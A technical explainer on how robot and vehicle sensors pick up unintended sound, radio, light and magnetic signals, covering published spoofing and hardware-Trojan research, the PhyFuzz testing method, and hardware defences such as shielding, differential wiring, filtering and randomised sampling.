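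A robot with a sensor outside the servo can correct some of the error. If interference slows one of a drone's motors, the gyroscope measures the resulting roll and the flight controller adjusts its commands, as it would in a gust. The correction fails if the interference blocks those commands. A simple robot arm may have no such sensor, since many basic servos don't report their angle to the controller.

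### Magnetic fields at wheels and joints

Many cars measure wheel speed magnetically. A toothed ring turns with the wheel, and each tooth that passes the sensor changes the magnetic field there. For a wheel of radius r with N teeth, the speed is

v = 2πr f/N

where f is the number of teeth that pass per second. With a radius of 0.3 metres and 48 teeth, 500 teeth per second corresponds to about 20 metres per second. In a passive sensor, the changing field induces a voltage in a coil. Active sensors contain electronics that also work at low speeds.

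Anti-lock brakes depend on wheel-speed readings. If one wheel suddenly slows much more than the car, the system treats it as locked and briefly releases its brake. A falsely low reading could therefore make the system release the brake on a wheel that is gripping well, and a falsely high one could keep it from detecting a locked wheel.

In *Non-invasive Spoofing Attacks for Anti-lock Braking Systems* (2015, first presented in 2013), Shoukry, Martin and colleagues describe a device they built to produce a false magnetic field near a wheel-speed sensor. One version of the attack overwhelmed the true signal, while the other cancelled it and replaced it with a speed the attacker chose. The device needed no change to the brake hardware, but it had to be close to the wheel. The researchers tested it only with industrial wheel-speed sensors and the decoders that read them, so its effect on a car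 braking on a road remains a prediction.

*Sensor Security* (2022) classifies this attack as in-band because the false field varies at the same frequencies as the real one. Whether it also counts as cross-domain coupling depends on whether the sensor's domain is defined by what it measures (rotation) or what it detects (magnetism).

Wheeled robots often add up such readings to estimate how far they have travelled, so false counts accumulate. If interference adds 1% to the counts of one wheel, then after 10 metres the robot's software overestimates that wheel's travel by 10 centimetres. With wheels half a metre apart, the computed heading is wrong by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

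Many magnetic sensors use the Hall effect. A current I flows through a thin plate, and a magnetic field B pushes the moving charges to one side, producing a voltage

V = IB/(nqd)

where n is the density of the charges, q the charge of each and d the thickness of the plate. The voltage depends on the total field, whatever its source. Brushless motors often use Hall sensors to find the position of the rotor, so that the controller can switch on the right coils. A wrong position would make the motor weak or jerky, or stop it. *Sensor Security* lists a 2020 attack on Hall sensors in power-grid equipment, which shows that the principle works outside cars but is no direct evidence about robots.

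A joint *encoder* measures the angle of a robot's joint. In a common magnetic design, a small magnet attached to the joint turns above a chip that measures the direction of the magnet's field. Suppose the magnet produces 50 millitesla at the chip and a stray field adds 1 millitesla at right angles. The measured direction changes by about 1.1 degrees, which moves the end of a 1-metre arm by 2 centimetres.

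The robot's own cables are unlikely to cause an error of this size. At a distance of 5 centimetres, a wire carrying 20 amps would ruin a compass reading but shift this encoder's reading by less than a tenth of a degree. A strong permanent magnet or a magnetic gripper close to the joint is a more plausible source. The error doesn't build up over time, because the encoder measures the angle directly instead of adding up measurements of rotation speed.

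These encoder figures were calculated from geometry, not measured on a robot arm. Researchers have studied steady magnetic fields less than other kinds of interference. Xiao and colleagues' survey groups attacks into those that use sound, lasers, radiated interference and interference through cables, with no category for a magnet placed near a sensor.

### From tested parts to walking robots

In experiments, false readings and interference have changed how complete drones, self-balancing vehicles and robot hands move, mostly at short range and under controlled conditions. The evidence for legged and humanoid robots is much weaker. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025). They drew on 89 studies and found that most examined a single threat without following its effects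 through the rest of the robot.

In the closest result the survey covers, a carefully chosen sequence of disturbances made the gait of four-legged robots unstable. The survey classes this as an attack on machine learning, so the result shows that a learned walking controller has weak points but doesn't show that sound or radio waves can reach them.

Humanoids use many of the same parts as the machines in the successful experiments, including IMUs, encoders and touch sensors, so the same couplings could affect them. But a false reading from one part would not necessarily make the robot fall. If a standing humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground relied entirely on an IMU with a false tilt of 1 degree, it would lean by 1 degree. This would shift its centre of mass by 1.6 centimetres, well within the length of its feet. A false tilt of 8 degrees would shift it by 12.5 centimetres,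 to the edge of a 25-centimetre foot centred under the body.

A walking robot has less margin for error at some points in its stride, since it often stands on one foot. It may also have a second estimate of its tilt, based on its leg joint angles and the contact of its feet with the ground. The effect of a false IMU reading then depends on how heavily the robot's fusion software weights the IMU relative to this second estimate.

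## How unexpected couplings are found

Experts found most of the couplings described so far by suspecting a particular path, such as sound into a gyroscope, and testing it by trial and error. In the study *PhyFuzz*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues describe this dependence on experts as a major obstacle for companies that want to test the sensors they buy. A more systematic search starts with analysis, before any physical testing.

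### A review on paper

The builder lists every source of energy on and around the robot, then every sensor and actuator, and asks for each pair whether the energy could reach the part and change what it does. For a delivery drone, the result might look like this, where a word names a known path, a question mark stands for a conceivable path that needs a test, and a dash means no obvious path.

| Source | IMU | Compass | Satellite receiver | Barometer | Camera | Release servo |
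|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and propellers | vibration | magnetism | ? | airflow | vibration | ? |
| Battery cables | ? | magnetism | – | – | ? | ? |
| Camera's data cable | ? | – | radio noise | ? | – | ? |
| Sunlight | heat | – | – | heat, light | glare | – |
| Loud sound outside | resonance | ? | ? | ? | gimbal | – |
| Nearby radio transmitter | data link | ? | radio noise | ? | data cable | command wire |
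| Parcel | – | magnetism | ? | – | – | – |

Of the 42 pairs, 16 have a known path and 14 need a test. Two of those 14 follow a suggestion by Xiao and colleagues that sound might disturb MEMS magnetometers and the MEMS clocks that some circuits use for timing. They list both effects as unexplored. Disturbing the clock could affect a satellite receiver, which depends on precise timing.

The parcel is in the table because a source of energy need not be part of the robot. A magnet with magnetic moment m produces a field on its axis of

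B = μ₀m / 2πr³

at a distance r. A strong magnet of one cubic centimetre, such as a parcel of loudspeakers might contain, has a moment of about 1 ampere square metre. At 30 centimetres its field is about 7 microtesla. In Britain, where the horizontal part of the Earth's field is about 20 microtesla, that could turn the compass reading by 20 degrees. The builder's calibration won't correct this, because the parcel wasn't there at the time.

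Xiao and colleagues suggest deciding which paths need a remedy by asking whether the sensor's working principle lets it respond to the signal at all, and whether the conversion is efficient enough to matter. They also point out that new paths can appear when the designer chooses the transducer, lays out the circuit, and packages and assembles the parts. The builder should therefore repeat the review after each of these stages.

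The method finds only the paths somebody thinks of. Datasheets rarely help, since manufacturers seldom document how a sensor responds to signals it was not designed to measure. Before the laser experiments on microphones, few reviewers would have written "heated air" in the table cell for light acting on a diaphragm.

### Frequency sweeps

The standard way to test for a possible coupling is a *frequency sweep*. The tester fixes the sensor in place, exposes it to sound or radio waves at one frequency at a time, and records the readings at each. A motionless gyroscope should read zero, so any reading that changes with the signal is false.

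Son and colleagues played 300 tones, 100 Hz apart, and took 1,000 readings from each gyroscope at every tone. Trippel and colleagues tested accelerometers in steps of 50 Hz and took 256 readings per tone, with another 256 in silence for comparison. They counted a tone as resonant if it changed the average reading or the standard deviation by at least 0.1 g.

The two statistics point to different parts of the circuit. A larger standard deviation means the vibration is getting through the filter and turning into a slower wave. A shifted average means the amplifier is clipping the signal unevenly.

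Recording only the standard deviation can miss a fault. Suppose a sensor takes exactly 100 readings a second and the test tones are successive multiples of 100 Hz. Every tone then aliases to a constant, so the standard deviation doesn't change. The average shifts, unless the readings fall where the wave crosses zero. Clock drift usually prevents an exact match, but choosing tones that are not multiples of the sampling rate is safer.

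The loudspeaker can also produce misleading results. When it plays 10,000 Hz, it also gives off a weak overtone at 20,000 Hz, and the sensor may be responding to that. Son and colleagues checked their speaker and found that distortion and noise made up less than 2% of its output at most frequencies. They also considered whether the speaker's vibrating case had shaken the sensors. If it had, all the gyroscopes should have responded at the same frequencies, but they didn't, and some never responded.

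A smaller frequency step makes the test slower but reduces the risk of missing a narrow resonance. In a hypothetical gyroscope with a natural frequency of 20,000 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.0005, the mass swings 1,000 times as far at resonance as it would under a steady push of the same force. If the nearest test tone is 50 Hz away, the factor is only about 200, and the response may disappear in the noise.

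Son and colleagues could not find the resonances listed in five gyroscopes' datasheets, even after halving the step of their frequency sweep to 50 Hz. The sweep also found resonances in three gyroscopes whose datasheets gave no information about resonance. A builder who relied on either the datasheets or the sweep alone would have missed some resonances.

Much finer steps are impractical. At 3 seconds per tone, a sweep of the audible range in steps of 0.1 Hz takes almost seven days, and it covers only one loudness, one direction and one type of signal.

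### Finding where the signal gets in

A sweep shows that a signal reaches the sensor, but not where it enters. For radio waves, the tester can shield every part except one, repeat the test, and then expose the next part instead. GhostTac used this method to trace interference in touch sensors to the electrode grid and the data line.

The shielding has to be good enough to stop a covered part from picking up radio waves. It can also change the result, because foil close to a circuit alters the frequencies at which its wires pick up those waves. Two parts may also form a loop that responds only when both are exposed. The tester should therefore try the reverse, covering only the suspected part and checking that the effect disappears.

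Foil doesn't separate paths that pass through the same part, so the tester has to change something that affects only one of them, such as the air pressure in the laser experiments on microphones.

### What ordinary tests leave out

Manufacturers test sensors thoroughly, but mostly for accuracy. They apply the quantity the sensor is meant to measure, within its normal range, and check how closely the readings match it. A gyroscope that responds to sound can still pass such a test on a turntable, because the test applies only rotation.

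*Electromagnetic compatibility* (EMC) tests check that a device doesn't emit too much interference and that it keeps working when exposed to some. But Zheng et al. and Xiao et al. consider them inadequate for finding couplings that an attacker could use. The tests cover a limited range of frequencies, and Zheng et al. add that the test signals are too weak and too uniform.

The strength of the field illustrates the gap. A typical immunity test exposes household equipment to 3 volts per metre and industrial equipment to 10. A transmitter that radiates P watts equally in all directions produces a field of about

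E = √(30P) / d

volts per metre at a distance of d metres. For 50 watts, this gives 39 volts per metre at 1 metre, and more than 10 anywhere within about 4 metres. Those test levels suit a device with no strong transmitter nearby, which is a reasonable assumption for accidental interference but not for deliberate interference.

A device generally passes an immunity test if it keeps working within limits set by its manufacturer. A small, steady error in a reading may fall within those limits, but it can grow large in a robot that adds up its readings over time. EMC tests also don't cover sound, light or heat, so a device can pass every one and still be sensitive to these.

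### How PhyFuzz searches

Software testers have long used *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzers track which parts of the code run for each input, then alter the inputs that reach new code to make the next ones. A sensor provides no comparable information, because the tester sees only its readings.

Zheng and colleagues adapted the method to physical signals. PhyFuzz describes each test signal by its amplitude (strength), frequency, starting phase and modulation (a slower pattern of variation in the wave's strength, frequency or phase). Nearly all earlier attacks used signals that these properties can describe, so the search can skip more complicated ones. It also favours very weak and very strong signals over medium ones, because weak signals tend to cause proportional effects and strong ones are more likely to reveal nonlinearity.

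The program starts by playing a random signal for 3 seconds and recording the sensor's output. It reduces the readings to ten features, such as their average, their standard deviation and the share of slow variation in them. It then compares each feature with its range in a long recording made without any signal. A feature within its range scores 0, and a feature outside it scores its distance from the range divided by the range's width. For example, if the average normally lies between 0.98 and 1.02 g, a test average of 1.14 g is 0.12 g above a range that is 0.04 g wide, so it scores 3.

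The result is a short list of whole numbers, which works equally well for a microphone and a thermometer. PhyFuzz treats a list it has not seen before as new coverage, on the assumption that a new pattern of errors may come from a new fault. Each signal then receives a score:

score = 0.2 × deviation + 0.8 × novelty

The deviation is a list's distance from the normal list, and the novelty is its distance from the most similar earlier list. Suppose one signal shifts the average by six widths, but an earlier signal had already shifted it by five. Its score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Another signal leaves the average alone and raises the standard deviation by three widths, which no earlier signal had done. If its nearest neighbour is the normal list, its score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The second signal scores higher because its effect is newer, even though it is smaller.

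The program takes the signal with the highest score and alters it to produce several more. It tries every type of modulation and changes the frequency more often than the strength. If changing a property produces nothing new, the program changes that property less often. When a whole round fails, it mixes the properties of different signals.

At the end, PhyFuzz repeats every signal whose deviation exceeded a threshold and keeps those that cause an error often enough. It then matches the errors to templates of known faults. Aliasing, for instance, often raises the standard deviation while leaving the average almost unchanged. Errors that fit no template go to a human analyst.

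### What it found

The researchers tested 13 sensors of nine types with sound, laser light and radio waves, and found 46 vulnerabilities, six of them previously undisclosed. Only one sensor, a CMOS camera, showed none. The researchers counted the way a signal enters a sensor and the way the circuit then distorts it as separate vulnerabilities, so sound acting on one accelerometer can account for three of the 46.

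Several of the new cases were in sensors that had received little attention, such as colour and light sensors. When the researchers repeated some radio tests with a 20-watt amplifier, the colour sensor's reading jumped at once, a humidity sensor's reading fell gradually, and the light sensor stopped communicating. These differences suggest that the radio signal affected each sensor through a different mechanism.

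Under the standard settings, a search took 6 to 7 hours for sound and ultrasound, 2 hours for laser light and 12 to 14 hours for radio waves. Testing one sensor with all three therefore takes about a day, plus time for the repeat tests.

The researchers also compared PhyFuzz with ordinary sweeps that used a similar number of tests. In each pair of figures, the sweep comes first and PhyFuzz second.

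| Sensor and signal | Errors found per 100 tests | Tests until the first error | Tests until the most types of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone, ultrasound | 16.7 / 21.6 | 1 / 1 | 2,802 / 37 |
| Accelerometer, sound | 6.7 / 7.3 | 388 / 63 | 2,098 / 100 |
| Gyroscope, sound and ultrasound | 1.6 / 2.5 | 400 / 121 | 800 / 300 |
| Pressure sensor, radio waves | 1.7 / 10.8 | 1,625 / 45 | 1,700 / 172 |

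Zheng and colleagues conclude that PhyFuzz finds the most types of fault 27 times as fast as the sweep on average. Most of this figure comes from the microphone, where the sweep played all 2,800 plain tones before it tried a modulated one, then found the remaining type of fault almost immediately. Without the microphone, PhyFuzz is about 11 times as fast on average.

The order of the tones also explains much of the difference in how quickly the sweep and PhyFuzz find a first error. A sweep starts at the lowest frequency, so it may spend hours in a range where nothing happens. If K of N tones cause an error and the tester plays them in random order, the first error comes after (N + 1)/(K + 1) tests on average. That is 15 tests for the accelerometer, 63 for the gyroscope and 57 for the pressure sensor. A shuffled sweep would probably have needed fewer tests than PhyFuzz for the first two sensors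 and nearly as few for the third.

The stronger reason to use PhyFuzz is that it varies the type of signal automatically. It found every sensitive range that the sweeps found, plus others in the gyroscope and the pressure sensor that responded only to modulated signals, which a plain-tone sweep would miss.

The researchers first reported the vulnerabilities to the sensors' sellers. Most said they would inform the makers, but two told the researchers to contact the makers directly. The makers they contacted, whose sensors had three of the six new vulnerabilities, asked for details and passed the reports to their security teams. The paper reports no fixes.

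### What a clean result means

PhyFuzz tested bare sensors from 10 centimetres away, with no extra amplifier during the search. That makes weak couplings easier to detect, but gives little indication of the range at which they would matter in a finished robot. The prototype couldn't produce magnetic fields or disturb the power supply, so it left out some of the sources in the drone's table. Zheng and colleagues excluded sensors that emit their own signals, such as lidar, and large sensor systems, which may respond only to signals from certain directions. They suggest testing the parts of large systems separately.

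The program also does not identify the cause of what it finds. For example, errors in a CCD camera matched none of the templates, and the researchers could not determine the cause even by hand.

A small effect on a bare sensor may still be important. Radio waves shifted one pressure sensor's reading by at most 0.4% of its range. Because that range is 800 hectopascals, the largest error was about 3 hectopascals, which would change a drone's height estimate by more than 25 metres. The possible coupling between the radio transmitter and the barometer was therefore worth testing.

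Some accelerometers responded at different frequencies from those reported in earlier studies of the same models. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in manufacturing and between batches. Trippel and colleagues had seen no difference between two samples of each model, but two samples bought together may well come from the same batch. A company that changes supplier or receives a new batch should therefore repeat at least part of the test.

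The PhyFuzz paper reports that radio waves shifted the readings of two MEMS accelerometers, by at most 4.8% and 0.7% of their range, but not those of two gyroscopes. The accelerometer results also seem to conflict with the survey by Xiao and colleagues, who say that ordinary EMI rarely affects MEMS sensors because their structures are too small to act as antennas. Xiao is an author of both papers.

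Both statements can be true. The radio waves in these tests were between 5 centimetres and about 4 metres long, thousands of times the size of a MEMS structure, so the wires and circuit board around the chip are likelier antennas. If they are the antennas, the MEMS structure's small size protects only that structure, and the same accelerometer could be sensitive on one board and resistant on another. Shielding the board while leaving the chip exposed would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment.

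Cameras present a similar puzzle. PhyFuzz found no effect of sound on two cameras without stabilisers, whereas low tones impaired object detection in the webcam that Los Alamos researchers fixed to a loudspeaker. The solid mount is the obvious difference, but PhyFuzz also measured statistical features of the picture, while the webcam study measured an object detector's output. Blur can leave some statistical features unchanged. If it spreads the light of a white pixel over its black neighbours, for example, the average brightness stays the same even though an edge has disappeared.

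A builder should test the sensor again on its board, in its housing and on the finished robot, with the motors running and the robot powered by its own battery. The builder should watch the outputs the robot acts on, such as its estimated height or the objects it detects. Flight logs can then show couplings that appear only in use, as they did when motor current disturbed compasses.

### Simulating the sensor and the software

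Designers could find some couplings before building the sensor. Xiao and colleagues propose *multiphysics simulation*, in which a computer divides a design into many small pieces and calculates how movement, heat and electric fields affect one another in each. Simulating a MEMS sensor this way could predict which sound frequencies will make its structure resonate. Simulating the electromagnetic field together with the amplifier circuit could show where radio waves get in.

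The basic quantity is simple for a mass m on a spring of stiffness k:

f₀ = (1/2π)√(k/m)

However, the result is very sensitive to the spring's dimensions. The stiffness of a thin beam that bends sideways grows with the cube of its width. If a beam designed to be 2 thousandths of a millimetre wide comes out 5% wider, it is about 16% stiffer, and the natural frequency rises by nearly 8%. For a gyroscope designed to resonate at 20,000 Hz, that is a shift of about 1,500 Hz. Designers can therefore use a simulation to find which frequency range to avoid or test closely, but they still need to measure the finished chip.

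A simulation contains only the physics its designer included, so a model of a microphone that leaves out light will never show that a laser can move the diaphragm. Robot builders can simulate how their robot's frame will vibrate, but they usually don't have the internal drawings of its sensors.

Flight software has its own automated tests. RVFuzzer (2019) varies the inputs to a drone's control software to find combinations that make the vehicle unstable. PGFuzz (2021) checks the vehicle's behaviour against written safety rules, such as one that a parachute should open only above a certain height. According to Zheng and colleagues, PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs in several autopilots.

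These programs work only with digital values, so they can show that a certain false reading would make a drone crash but can't determine whether sound, light or radio waves could produce that reading. PhyFuzz has the opposite limitation. Its search ends at the sensor's output, so it can't show how a false reading would affect the robot. Testers could combine the two methods by recording false readings from a physical test and feeding them to the flight software in a simulator. The recording should preserve the irregular timing of real readings, because drones that survived false oscillations in a perfectly timed simulation crashed when the timing was irregular.

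### Sensors that someone has altered

All these tests rely on the robot's sensor having the same circuit as the one in the laboratory. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if someone in the supply chain changes that circuit. They altered the analogue circuits of 14 sensors so that each worked normally until a particular physical signal arrived, such as ultrasound or laser light. This is a form of *hardware Trojan*, a hidden malicious change to a circuit.

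Some alterations added a small circuit that detected the signal. Others only adjusted or replaced existing parts to worsen a natural weakness, such as uneven clipping in an amplifier. The changes made resistant sensors susceptible. Under the same sound, an unaltered inclination sensor read correctly, while the altered one was wrong by up to 159 degrees.

In one case, the only alteration was a longer wire. With 1-centimetre wires, radio waves could lower a temperature sensor's reading by 2.2 °C or raise it by 5.6 °C. With 10-centimetre wires, they could lower it by 11.6 °C or raise it by 27.1 °C. A builder who lengthens a cable to fit a different housing could unintentionally make a sensor more sensitive to radio waves in the same way, which is another reason to test after assembly.

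Accuracy tests are unlikely to expose such changes. Without the trigger signal, the altered sensors' readings were on average more than 97% similar to those of unaltered ones, and the differences were within the error tolerance of many commercial sensors. Their noise, drift and response time also changed by less than 5%. The power consumption of some low-power sensors changed by more than 10%, but it can vary much more than that in normal use.

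Testing with unusual sound, light and radio signals has a better chance, since it may happen to trigger the hidden response. It will miss a circuit that responds only to a particular pattern or to a signal that lasts longer than the test. PhyFuzz, for example, plays each signal for only 3 seconds by default.

A buyer can also compare a sensor's *impedance* (how much its circuit resists alternating current) or its faint radio emissions with those of a sensor known to be genuine. Wang and colleagues expect this to reveal some of the added circuits. They consider it much less effective against small adjustments to existing parts, and a longer wire might well go undetected.

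The experiments show that such alterations can work, but they are not evidence that anyone has sold altered sensors. The researchers prototyped most of the added circuits on separate boards, but also fitted one into a 10 by 25 millimetre microphone module. They demonstrated the effects on braking and flight only in simulation. For most robot builders, an unnoticed change of batch or cable is probably a more common problem than an altered sensor. Testing a few sensors from each delivery would help to catch both.

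## Hardware design that keeps unwanted signals out

When a test shows that an outside signal changes a sensor's readings, the builder can block the signal at its source, on the way to the sensor, in the transducer, in the circuit or during sampling. Blocking it at one stage should be enough, because the signal has to pass through all of them. Yan and colleagues nevertheless suggest defending against every known weakness in the chain, so that an attacker would have to rely entirely on new ones.

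### Sources, distance and mounts

Reducing unwanted signals at their source works only for signals from the robot's own parts, not for outside signals such as sound from someone else's loudspeaker. Halving a propeller's imbalance halves the vibration it causes, and a filter on the motors' power supply keeps their switching noise away from the sensors.

Moving a sensor a few centimetres helps mainly against nearby sources of interference. Moving a motion sensor from 5 to 10 centimetres away from a noisy fan roughly halves the sound pressure it receives from the fan, but makes almost no difference to sound from 2 metres away. Placement matters most for the compass, which can't sit inside a magnetic shield because it has to sense the Earth's field.

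Turning a part can reduce interference as well as moving it can. A wire loop picks up only the magnetic field that passes through it, so a loop edge-on to the field picks up almost nothing, and one tilted 10 degrees from there picks up 17% of the maximum. Sound disturbs an accelerometer along the direction the sound travels, so a builder can point the least important axis at a noisy fan. However, an attacker can aim a field or sound at the part from another direction.

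Soft mounts reduce vibration that arrives through the frame. If the sensor on its mount has a natural frequency f_m, the share of a faster vibration f that gets through is about

1/((f/f_m)² − 1)

A mount with a natural frequency of 40 Hz passes only 4% of a motor's 200 Hz vibration to the sensor. If the motor slows to 60 Hz, the mount passes 80%, and close to 40 Hz it amplifies the vibration. The mount must also be stiff enough for the sensor to follow the robot's real movements. It does little against airborne sound, which pushes on the sensor's package directly.

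### Barriers against sound, radio waves and light

Son and colleagues tested how well a paper box, an acrylic panel, an aluminium plate and foam each shielded one gyroscope chip from sound. Yongdae Kim, one of the researchers, told the technology magazine CIO, "With a good casing, you can prevent most of our attacks." That may be true of a casing designed to block sound, but ordinary casings are unreliable. A phone that the team had expected to withstand sound later proved vulnerable.

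A barrier that weakens sound by 20 decibels cuts the pressure to a tenth, so the loudspeaker has to be ten times closer. That would reduce the longest range measured for a motion sensor from nearly 8 metres to about 80 centimetres. A loudspeaker 20 decibels louder would restore the original range.

Low-pitched sound is harder to block. As a rule, a solid panel blocks about 6 decibels more for each doubling of the sound's frequency or of the panel's weight per area. Accelerometers usually resonate at lower frequencies than gyroscopes, so they need heavier barriers. In 2018, Bolton and colleagues used foam to protect hard disks from sound. The foam helped considerably, but it didn't weaken the lower frequencies, and it raised the temperature by 10 °C. In a robot, extra heat can make motion sensors drift.

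Li and colleagues list two alternatives to foam for a drone's gimbal: fabric made of fine metal fibres, and acoustic metamaterials, whose small repeated structures block particular frequencies. They expect all three to add weight, cost and complexity, and warn that strong sound may still get through.

A metal enclosure is the usual barrier against radio waves. The waves drive currents in the metal, which weaken the field inside it. The field falls to about 37% of its surface strength over a distance called the *skin depth*, which for copper is about 0.002 mm at 1 GHz but more than 9 mm at 50 Hz. Thin foil can therefore stop radio waves, but it hardly weakens the slowly changing magnetic field of a power cable, and a steady magnetic field passes through it.

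Foo Kune and colleagues found that even a shield with large gaps weakened injected signals by 40 decibels, to a hundredth of their voltage. When the amplifier rectifies the interference, the resulting offset falls to a ten-thousandth of its unshielded value, because it depends on the square of the voltage.

An opening in a shielded enclosure leaks strongly once it is about half a wavelength long, which is 15 centimetres at 1 gigahertz and 1.5 centimetres at 10 gigahertz. A cable can also carry interference into the enclosure unless a filter blocks it at the entry point.

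Some sensors can't work behind a closed barrier. Selvaraj and colleagues note that a light sensor can work inside a wire mesh that keeps out radio waves, but that a magnetic shield would also block the light. A microphone needs an opening for sound, but the opening can bend. Sound at 1,000 Hz has a wavelength of 34 centimetres and easily follows a bend a few millimetres across, whereas laser light hits the wall. A dark lining would absorb most of the light that might otherwise reflect towards the diaphragm. For a barometer, dark, open foam lets slow pressure changes through while reducing wind and sunlight.

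Lidar has to receive light from outside, but its designers can limit when it does so, from which directions and at which wavelengths. Yan and colleagues report proposals for all three. A lidar with a range of 100 metres needs to receive light for only 0.67 microseconds after each pulse, which is about 3% of the time at 50,000 pulses a second. Limiting reception to this window rejects light that arrives at other times, but a continuous radio signal would still be present during every window.

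### Moving or lowering the resonance

A transducer is safer if its resonance lies far from any likely source of sound. For an accelerometer, this usually means stiffer springs and a higher natural frequency f₀. Trippel and colleagues point out that stiffer springs make the sensor less sensitive. The displacement under an acceleration a is

d = a/(4π²f₀²)

so doubling the natural frequency cuts the displacement to a quarter. At 5,000 Hz, the Earth's gravity moves the mass by about 10 millionths of a millimetre, and at 10,000 Hz by only 2.5. The amplifier then has to magnify the signal four times as much to give the same output, and it also magnifies any radio interference from the wires in front of it. A change that protects against sound can therefore make another coupling worse.

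More damping lowers the resonance peak. Raising the damping ratio from 0.005 to 0.05 reduces the peak from 100 times the steady displacement to 10 times. Damping is less useful in a gyroscope, which relies on a strong resonance to keep its mass vibrating. Son and colleagues therefore proposed moving the gyroscope's resonance to a less critical frequency band.

Microphones are easier to protect because they don't need to respond to ultrasound. Xiao and colleagues cite studies that recommend making microphones insensitive to it, which blocks inaudible voice commands without affecting how they pick up speech.

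### Paired wires and a clean supply

The wires carrying the weak signal from the transducer to the amplifier should be as short as possible. The outgoing and return wires also form a loop in which a radio wave induces a voltage. Two wires 10 centimetres long and 1 millimetre apart enclose 1 square centimetre, and halving the gap halves both this area and the induced voltage. Twisting the wires works better, because the loop turns over at every twist and the voltages in neighbouring twists oppose each other.

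A *differential* circuit carries the signal as the difference between two wires and amplifies only that difference. Interference that affects both wires equally cancels out. If the signal is s, and the interference is n on one wire and (1 − δ)n on the other, the amplifier receives

s + δn

A differential input subtracts the voltage on one wire from the voltage on another, which cancels most of the interference that reaches both. If the signal is 1 millivolt, the interference is 50 millivolts and the mismatch between the two sides is 1%, the error is 0.5 millivolts instead of 50. Foo Kune and colleagues found that differential inputs weakened injected signals by up to 30 decibels, so an attacker would need up to a thousand times the power for the same effect. The subtraction can fail if the interference is strong enough to overload the amplifier's input.

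When the two wires can't match closely, designers can add a separate wire that picks up the interference but not the sensor's signal. Yan and colleagues describe how a circuit can then subtract a scaled copy of this wire's voltage from the reading.

Noise can also reach the amplifier through its power supply. A circuit's *power supply rejection* measures how well it keeps this noise out of the signal. With a rejection of 60 decibels, a 100-millivolt ripple on the supply adds 0.1 millivolts to the signal. Rejection usually gets worse at high frequencies, so a circuit that blocks mains hum may still let through fast switching noise. Xiao and colleagues cite work that improved rejection by redesigning the voltage regulator.

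### Why the filter comes first

A filter can separate two signals only while they have different frequencies. Suppose a loud tone makes an accelerometer's transducer produce a 5,000 Hz wave of 0.1 volts. The amplifier multiplies this by 100, but its output can only range from −2 to +1 volts, so it clips the 10-volt wave unevenly and the output averages about −0.45 volts. A filter after the amplifier removes the oscillation but leaves the −0.45 volts, which looks exactly like a steady acceleration.

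If a filter in front of the amplifier weakens the 5,000 Hz wave a hundredfold, the wave enters the amplifier at 0.001 volts and leaves at 0.1 volts, well within the amplifier's range. The amplifier doesn't clip it, so the wave still averages zero, and a second filter can remove most of what remains.

Trippel and colleagues note that some accelerometers already have a filter in front of the amplifier. The filter needs extra parts but may not use more power. The alternative is an amplifier with a wider range, which takes up more chip area and uses more power. Filtering before the amplifier has reduced false offsets from radio interference by a factor of up to 12.5, although the extra parts can be bulky and add noise.

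The filter must also come before the analog-to-digital converter, because once the converter has aliased a fast wave into a slow one, a digital filter can't separate the result from slow movement. In gyroscopes, a fast signal can become a slow one even before it reaches the converter, because the electronics shift the mass's vibration to a lower frequency. Khazaaleh and colleagues found in 2019 that a 10 Hz filter did not weaken a gyroscope's false readings, even though the sound that caused them was at thousands of hertz.

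A filter in the right place may still be too weak. Most of the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues analysed took fewer than 1,500 readings a second, so the filter's cutoff should be 750 Hz or below. Most resonated above 2,500 Hz. A simple one-stage filter with a 750 Hz cutoff lets through 29% of the amplitude of a 2,500 Hz wave, and three such stages let through about 2%. Lowering the cutoff to 250 Hz reduces the one-stage figure to 10%, but the sensor then can't accurately measure vibration above 250 Hz. Designers can therefore add filter stages, accept a narrower measurement range, or use stiffer springs to raise the sensor's resonant frequency.

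### Random and paired readings

If the filter can't be improved, changing when the converter takes its readings can prevent a steady false value. Trippel and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. Both rely on the designer knowing the mass's resonant frequency, because sound moves the mass strongly only near that frequency.

*Randomised sampling* adds a random delay of up to one cycle of the resonance before each reading, then averages several readings. *Out-of-phase sampling* takes readings in pairs, half a cycle apart, and averages each pair. A true movement hardly changes in half a cycle, but the false vibration reverses, so averaging the pair largely cancels it.

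A hypothetical accelerometer resonates at 5,000 Hz and takes 1,000 readings a second. The true acceleration is 0.2 g, and a tone adds a wave with a peak of 1 g. Readings taken at regular intervals always fall at the same point in this wave, where it adds 0.8 g. A full cycle lasts 0.2 milliseconds, so the random delays range from 0 to 0.2 milliseconds and the paired readings are 0.1 milliseconds apart.

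| Sampling | Readings in g | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random delays of 0.06, 0.18, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.14 ms | −0.62, 1.20, 0.49, −0.60, 0.52 | 0.20 |
| One pair, half a cycle apart | 1.00, −0.60 | 0.20 |

The five random delays in this example happen to be evenly spread. In practice they won't be, so the typical error after N readings is about 0.71/√N times the wave's peak, or 0.32 g after five readings and 0.07 g after a hundred.

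Trippel and colleagues tested both methods on two accelerometers with analogue outputs. They used sound to make each sensor report a false acceleration that switched between fixed levels, and both methods reduced that false acceleration. Neither method helps when the amplifier has clipped the signal, because the resulting offset is constant.

Random delays can also bring back the slow noise that irregular timing caused in Jeong and colleagues' drone tests. For a false rotation that peaks at 100 degrees per second, averaging ten random readings leaves an error of about 22 degrees per second. Averaging a hundred reduces the error to about 7 degrees per second, but at 1,000 readings a second it delays the result by about 50 milliseconds. The method therefore seems better suited to measuring a slowly changing tilt than to stabilising a drone.

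Paired readings respond faster, but their effectiveness depends on the tone's frequency. Two readings a time τ apart leave a fraction |cos(πfτ)| of a false wave with frequency f. In the example, 3% of the false wave remains when the tone is 2% above the resonance. A false wave at a second resonance of 10,000 Hz would not be reduced, because the readings would be a whole cycle apart.

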